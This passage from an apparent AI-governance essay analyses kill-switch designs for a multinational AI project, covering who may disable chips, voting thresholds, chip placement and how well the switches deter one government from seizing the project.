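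Forethought's note gives the leaders of all founding members access to the switches, but doesn't specify whether one leader can act alone. If one can, any of the nine governments could shut down the project, and so could an outsider who takes over one government's switch. An outsider with a 20% chance of taking over each switch would succeed 87% of the time. If a shutdown required four founders, that chance would fall to 9%. Under the 6-of-9 rule, four founders can also keep the weights locked, so the same minority could stop both the model and the chips.

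Founders might hesitate to use a switch that would also hurt them. Rodriguez raises this objection to Kokotajlo's plan, citing the researcher Tom Davidson. A country under nuclear attack would probably strike back, but a country whose economy depends on AI might tolerate a violation rather than lose its own chips in retaliation. Kokotajlo wants destruction to be damaging, so that governments use it only against something worse. He concedes that they might back down if a violation seemed likely to turn out fine. In Forethought's project, the allies would face this choice if they relied on the American data centres for their hospitals, companies and armies.

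*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Kokotajlo's plan, adds that governments could use the switches in unrelated disputes. A country that depended less on AI than its rival might gain if both lost their chips. The critique points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts would disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. The plan includes no procedure for settling such disagreements before someone destroys the chips.

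These problems are somewhat smaller for Forethought's founders. They have voting rules and would notice if soldiers occupied a data centre and expelled the inspectors, but they would probably not notice an engineer copying a checkpoint. The switches can therefore deter an open seizure much better than secret preparations for one.

### Founders that can destroy only their own chips

Lukas Finnveden suggested the milder variant in MacAskill's footnote, in which each founding member can destroy only its own chips. This would prevent one government from shutting down everyone else. How much it would restrain the United States depends on where each founder's chips are, which the footnote does not specify.

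Suppose that the United States owns half of the chips and the other eight founders own the rest. If each founder keeps its chips at home, the eight allies can destroy only their own. That would stop the United States from capturing those chips, but it would leave the American half untouched and the allies with nothing to run their copy of the model on. They would do better to keep their chips and unlock the weights.

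If every data centre instead contains the same mixture, half of the chips in American buildings belong to the allies. By destroying those, they would leave the United States with a quarter of the project's chips on its territory:

| Arrangement | Project chips left on US territory after the other eight act | Time to repeat a five-month training run | What one ally can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
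| Any founder can stop every data centre | None | Impossible without other chips | Stop the whole project |
| Founders keep their own chips at home | 50% | 10 months | Destroy its own chips, at home |
| Every data centre mixes the founders' chips | 25% | 20 months | Destroy its own chips, including those in the US |

The mixed arrangement lets the allies make a real threat, but no single ally can end the project. The United States can make the same threat against chips on allied territory, and it might consider this fair.

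The mechanism would have to work inside an American building that American soldiers might already have occupied, so it can't depend on an order arriving. The chips would have to act by themselves when their owner's permits stopped. If they destroyed themselves, a long network failure could ruin billions of dollars' worth of hardware. Chips that stop until their owner renews the permit would be safer, but they would give the host time to look for a way to restart them.
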